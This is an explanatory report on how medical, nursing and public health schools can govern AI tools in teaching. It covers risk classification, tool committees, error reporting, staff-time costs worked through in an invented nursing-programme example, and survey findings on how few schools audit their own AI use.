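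None of these models has been shown to reduce the number of errors that reach students. Patil and colleagues proposed theirs in a viewpoint and Zhou and colleagues in a perspective article, and neither group tested its model. Patil and colleagues say research is still needed on which governance structures reduce risk. *SCALES-AI* draws on a literature review, three workshops and stakeholder feedback, and it includes a form on which staff can record and compare independent ratings. As a simple first test, a school could ask three people to use the form to rate the same ten uses separately. If they disagree about the insulin tutor, the scale isn't yet reliable enough for deciding how closely to supervise the tutor.

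### Five steps for introducing a tool

Patil and colleagues recommend that a school begin with a learning problem and decide what would count as improvement. It then follows five steps:

1. Classify the use by its stakes, the AI's autonomy and the sensitivity of the data.
2. Choose an approved tool and set privacy limits.
3. Test it locally with teachers and students before full use.
4. Monitor its output, students' experience and any unequal effects. If the tool can take actions, such as sending messages, log those too.
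5. Revise or withdraw the activity when the evidence, the model or the curriculum changes.

It makes sense to classify a use by risk before choosing a tool, because a school that has already paid for an AI tutor has an incentive to decide that tutoring is low-risk.

The last step needs a threshold, because a department can easily put off acting "when the evidence changes". The emergency medicine proposal suggests measures including accuracy, how often output is unsafe, how much editing teachers have to do and how much time they save. Editing is a useful early sign, because if lecturers spend longer correcting drafts each month, the department can stop using the tool without waiting for proof that a student was harmed.

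### Owners, committees and tool lists

Patil and colleagues say that each activity that uses AI should have a named owner, a defined group of learners, a statement of permitted data, a review process and a plan for evaluating results. The owner notices when a review is overdue or a supplier has changed its model. Rutgers School of Nursing's *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Education, Research, Scholarship, and Practice* (2026) names the entire faculty as the policy owner. That may suit a policy that the faculty approves by vote, but each tool still needs one person to respond to problems, such as a student's message about a wrong dose, and a deputy for when that person is away.

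A committee decides whether the owner may go ahead. In AACOM's model policy, executive leaders set the strategy for AI and a separate committee evaluates each tool. This division is sensible because a dean who has publicly promised an "AI-enabled curriculum" would find it hard to reject that curriculum's main product.

The committee also needs members with different kinds of expertise. At Burrell College of Osteopathic Medicine, staff may use only AI tools that the IT office has approved for security and compliance. An IT office can find out where a company stores students' data, but it would need a clinician to tell whether a simulated patient's symptoms make sense. Zhou and colleagues would include teachers, trainees, ethicists and IT security experts on the committee.

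Patil and colleagues would have schools judge a tool on at least:

- how the company protects and retains data;
- evidence of accuracy and bias testing relevant to the intended use;
- openness about model versions and training data;
- compatibility with the school's login and security systems;
- cost, including whether all students will have access;
- a process for reviewing it again.

The list leaves out whether anyone has time to oversee the tool. A committee should ask the owner for the reviewers' names and an estimate of their hours, and refuse the request if no reviewers have time set aside. The committee needs the power to refuse, because otherwise it can only record its doubts.

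Approved tools then go on a list. AACOM's template sorts them by the data that staff may enter, for example public data only or patient information as well. Lecturers also need to know what they can use each tool for, because a chatbot that is secure enough for patient records can still write poor questions about children's doses. Each entry should therefore also give the approved uses, the owner, the version tested and the date of the next review.

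Staff also need to be able to find the rules. The AAMC says the best practice is often a central, stand-alone AI policy that other documents refer to. If the student handbook, the IT rules and the assessment policy each have their own paragraph on AI, they will probably contradict one another within a year.

### Training, time and error reports

In the AAMC's surveys of 2024 and 2025, 78% of medical schools in the United States and Canada offered training in generative AI, 74% covered ethical use and 56% gave guidance on how to write prompts. The figures don't show how many teachers attended or whether anyone practised finding errors, which reviewers have to do. A department that plants errors to test reviewers could also use them for training, by showing reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

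Protected time means hours in a lecturer's workload plan, with other work removed to make room. *Faculty perspectives on artificial intelligence in medical education*, a small survey that 13 of 17 course directors completed in autumn 2025, points to the need for it. Limited time and lack of resources were the most common barriers to using AI, each mentioned by six respondents (46%).

Zhou and colleagues want error reporting to be mandatory. A useful form takes two minutes to complete and records what the AI produced, who saw it and what someone has done about it. It should also cover errors that a reviewer caught, because these reveal the tool's weaknesses before a student learns something false. A rise in reports after a programme introduces the form may only mean that people are using it.

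A central register of reports also connects programmes that share a tool. If the pharmacy school finds that an AI tutor confuses two insulins, the nursing school needs to know that day. The register can alert the nursing school only if the tool list shows that both schools use the tutor.

AACOM's template provides for periodic review of the policy but does not describe how to withdraw a tool. A withdrawal rule should state what triggers suspension, who can order it without waiting for a meeting, and who decides whether the tool is reinstated. The person who suspends a tool shouldn't need to prove that it is faulty, since a week without a practice tutor usually does students little harm.

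### Invented example: a nursing programme introduces two tools

A nursing programme with 100 second-year students wants to use a general-purpose chatbot to draft a bank of 240 practice questions on medicines. It also wants to use a commercial simulated patient with six cases. A pharmacology lecturer is responsible for the question bank, and the simulation lead for the simulated patient.

Under the model by Patil and colleagues, the question bank is at level 4 and the simulated patient at level 3. The company also offers to rate each student's readiness for placement from the practice conversations. This feature would be at level 5 if a person made the final decision. The company cannot show how well its ratings match those of placement supervisors, so the committee rejects the rating feature and approves the rest. The contract requires notice of any model change, and lecturers may not enter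 details of students or patients into the chatbot.

The pharmacology lecturer decides in advance that reviewers must catch at least 80% of planted errors. A colleague plants 20 in the first 80 drafts, and the reviewer catches 12. Five of the eight missed errors are in children's doses, and the reviewer has only worked with adults. A children's nurse re-reads the batch and joins the review team. In the next test, the team catches 17 of 20. With so few planted errors, some of the improvement may be luck.

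In trial conversations for one case, the simulated patient mentions a penicillin allergy in her first reply, so students would not learn to ask about it. The simulation lead changes the instructions, repeats the conversations and then tests all six cases with ten students before opening them to everyone.

In week six, a simulated patient with diabetes tells a student that she takes extra insulin whenever she feels shaky. Shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar, which extra insulin would make worse. Real patients have such misunderstandings, so the remark isn't necessarily a fault in the simulation. But the student doesn't correct her, and the AI's feedback praises the student's listening without mentioning the danger. The student later reads about low blood sugar and reports the problem.

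The simulation lead suspends the case that afternoon, searches the logs and finds that three other students had similar conversations. All four receive a correction. The lead adds the point to the marking criteria and the conversation to the test set. The case reopens once it passes the tests. A paramedic programme that uses the same product sees the report in the register and checks its own cases.

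The table estimates the staff time. The minutes for drafting, first review and corrections come from the Hong Kong study, and the assumption that reviewers discard a quarter of drafts comes from the American pathology questions. The other figures are guesses that a programme should replace with its own.

| When | Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Drafting questions | 320 drafts, 2.7 minutes each | 14 |
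| Once | First review | 320 drafts, 9 minutes each | 48 |
| Once | Corrections | 240 questions, 3 minutes each | 12 |
| Once | Re-reading the first batch | 80 drafts, 9 minutes each | 12 |
| Once | Second review of doses and emergencies | 60 questions, 9 minutes each | 9 |
| Once | Planted-error tests | 2 tests, 4 hours each | 8 |
| Once | Contract and privacy checks | | 12 |
| Once | Writing and checking patient scripts | 6 scripts, 4 hours each | 24 |
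| Once | Trial conversations | 60 conversations, 10 minutes each | 10 |
| Once | Pilot with ten students | | 6 |
| Yearly | Checking questions against new guidance | 240 questions, 3 minutes each | 12 |
| Yearly | Reports about questions | 20 reports, 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Yearly | Random sample of conversations | 120 conversations, 5 minutes each | 10 |
| Yearly | Conversations chosen for risk | 60 conversations, 5 minutes each | 5 |
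| Yearly | Reports about the simulated patient | 24 reports, 15 minutes each | 6 |
| Yearly | Repeating the test set | 2 runs, 4 hours each | 8 |

Setting up both tools takes 155 hours, including 103 for the question bank. Keeping them running takes 46 hours a year. If an hour of staff time costs £50, setup costs £7,750 and upkeep costs £2,300 a year, excluding the licence fee.

The question bank still saves time. Writing 240 questions without AI would take about 230 hours at the rate of the human writers in Hong Kong, though practice questions for nurses are probably quicker to write than questions for a specialist examination. The simulated patient may not save any time. It gives students practice that staff had no time to provide, so the 29 hours a year it needs are extra work.

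If students hold 1,200 conversations in a year and staff find no serious errors in a random sample of 120, up to about 28 of the 1,200 could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

### How many schools have such arrangements

Schools seem better at approving AI tools than at checking them afterwards. The AAMC's surveys found that about three-quarters of medical schools had a formal programme for reviewing and approving AI tools. In *An audit of AI-related documents across U.S. Medical schools*, Rush, Byram and colleagues (2025) found that 146 of 198 institutions with medical schools had published AI documents by autumn 2024. Of these, 119 covered academic honesty and plagiarism, but only 10 covered audit and compliance.

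The typical institution covered eight of the 24 topics that Rush and colleagues considered part of an ideal policy. Formal policies covered more of the topics (44.0%) than other documents, such as guidance pages (30.4%). The researchers could read only public documents, so some schools may have had audit procedures on internal pages, and others have probably written them since. But many schools published detailed rules on cheating with AI and nothing on how they check their own use of it.

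Public health schools in the United States look similar. *Investigating the use of generative AI policies among ASPPH member schools* began with 155 documents, 23 of which had no guidance on AI. Most of the rest lacked two or more of the features the researchers required, which left 18 policies to analyse. That number depends heavily on these requirements, so it doesn't mean only 18 schools had rules.

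Many teachers don't know their school's rules on AI. AACOM's *Strategic Overview & Phases of AI in OME* (2026) reports a survey of 715 teachers at 49 osteopathic medical schools and campuses. More than 60% used AI at least weekly, but only 16.9% knew of rules that applied to both students and teachers, and almost half could not say whether their school had any AI policy. These are percentages of teachers rather than schools, so some of the teachers who were unsure may work at schools that have a policy.

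*Faculty Development Needs in AI* (Speicher, 2026) reports that AACOM sent the survey through faculty mailing lists in autumn 2025 and that teachers volunteered to take part. These volunteers are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, who may know even less about the rules. A school can check how well its own staff know the rules by asking 20 lecturers which tools they may use for exam questions and whom they would tell about an error.

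### What smaller and poorer schools can afford

Most of the work in the nursing example stays the same with fewer students. The questions need the same review for 25 students as for 100, so setting up both tools would take more than six hours per student instead of about an hour and a half. Sampling would also take nearly as much time, because staff would still have to read about 100 conversations to reach a similar conclusion, even with 300 a year instead of 1,200.

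A department's size may affect whether it uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption, Policies, and Goals in Family Medicine* surveyed department chairs and found that departments using AI had a median of 40 full-time faculty, compared with 25.5 in the others. Larger departments may have more time for new tools, or may be more likely to include someone who wants to try them. Departments set aside very little of their own money for AI, perhaps because they relied on central IT spending.

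A school that belongs to a large health system can draw on that system's policies and staff, as Geisinger College of Health Sciences in Pennsylvania does. In *Recommendations and Action Steps to Deploy AI in Medical Education*, DiMattia, Mulrine and colleagues describe how the college's data governance committee, set up in October 2023, adapted the health system's policies on privacy, security and AI. Staff request projects on a standard form, and approved projects go to a team of analysts from the college and the health system. Requests can still exceed the analysts' time, so the college has to choose between them.

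The college's first AI project was an admissions model, trained on earlier decisions to predict which applicants would be invited to interview. DiMattia and colleagues estimate that it saves committee members 2,400 hours a year. The team met weekly to compare the model's output with past decisions, gave reviewers a way to override it and continues to audit the model for fairness. A small independent school could buy similar software but would struggle to provide analysts to check it.

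Writing the rules can take a lot of time too. *Developing institutional guidelines for artificial intelligence use in health professions programmes* (Abd Razak, Ebenezer and colleagues, 2025) describes how IMU University in Kuala Lumpur brought together 44 teachers, nine support staff and six students for a three-hour meeting to draft its AI guidelines. Working in six groups, they produced 207 points, which the organisers condensed into eight themes. The meeting took 177 person-hours, more than the nursing programme needed to set up both its tools. Involving so many people may make them more willing to follow the guidelines, but Abd Razak and colleagues had not yet evaluated the guidelines' effects. They expected limited resources to be one of the barriers to carrying them out.

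A smaller school could start from AACOM's free policy templates and checklists instead. AACOM advises against using them unmodified, and they were last revised in February 2025, so someone still has to update them. For day-to-day work, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues suggest a simpler routine of checking each draft once for accuracy and once for bias and possible harm. The fictional faculty in their example, which has few staff to design courses, adds a one-page statement on AI use and a shared log of its prompts.

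Software that is inexpensive to build still needs oversight. *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* describes a simulated patient that speaks Malay, built with a method that needs much less computing power than retraining a whole model. Such a tool could help schools that are short of actors, simulation rooms or clinical supervisors. But the researchers did not measure how often it gives unsafe or invented information, and they still consider faculty oversight necessary. Schools with few supervisors may struggle most to provide that oversight, even though they may have the greatest need for the tool.

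Doing without AI tools doesn't remove the risk either. Patil and colleagues warn of an "AI divide", in which students at poorer schools have less access to the best systems and are more exposed to unvetted free ones. A school with 50 hours a year to spare could share a reviewed question bank with two neighbouring schools, with each school checking a third of the questions, and delay introducing the simulated patient until it has the staff for it. It could also tell students which free chatbot its staff have tested and for which topics, which would take little time beyond the testing itself.
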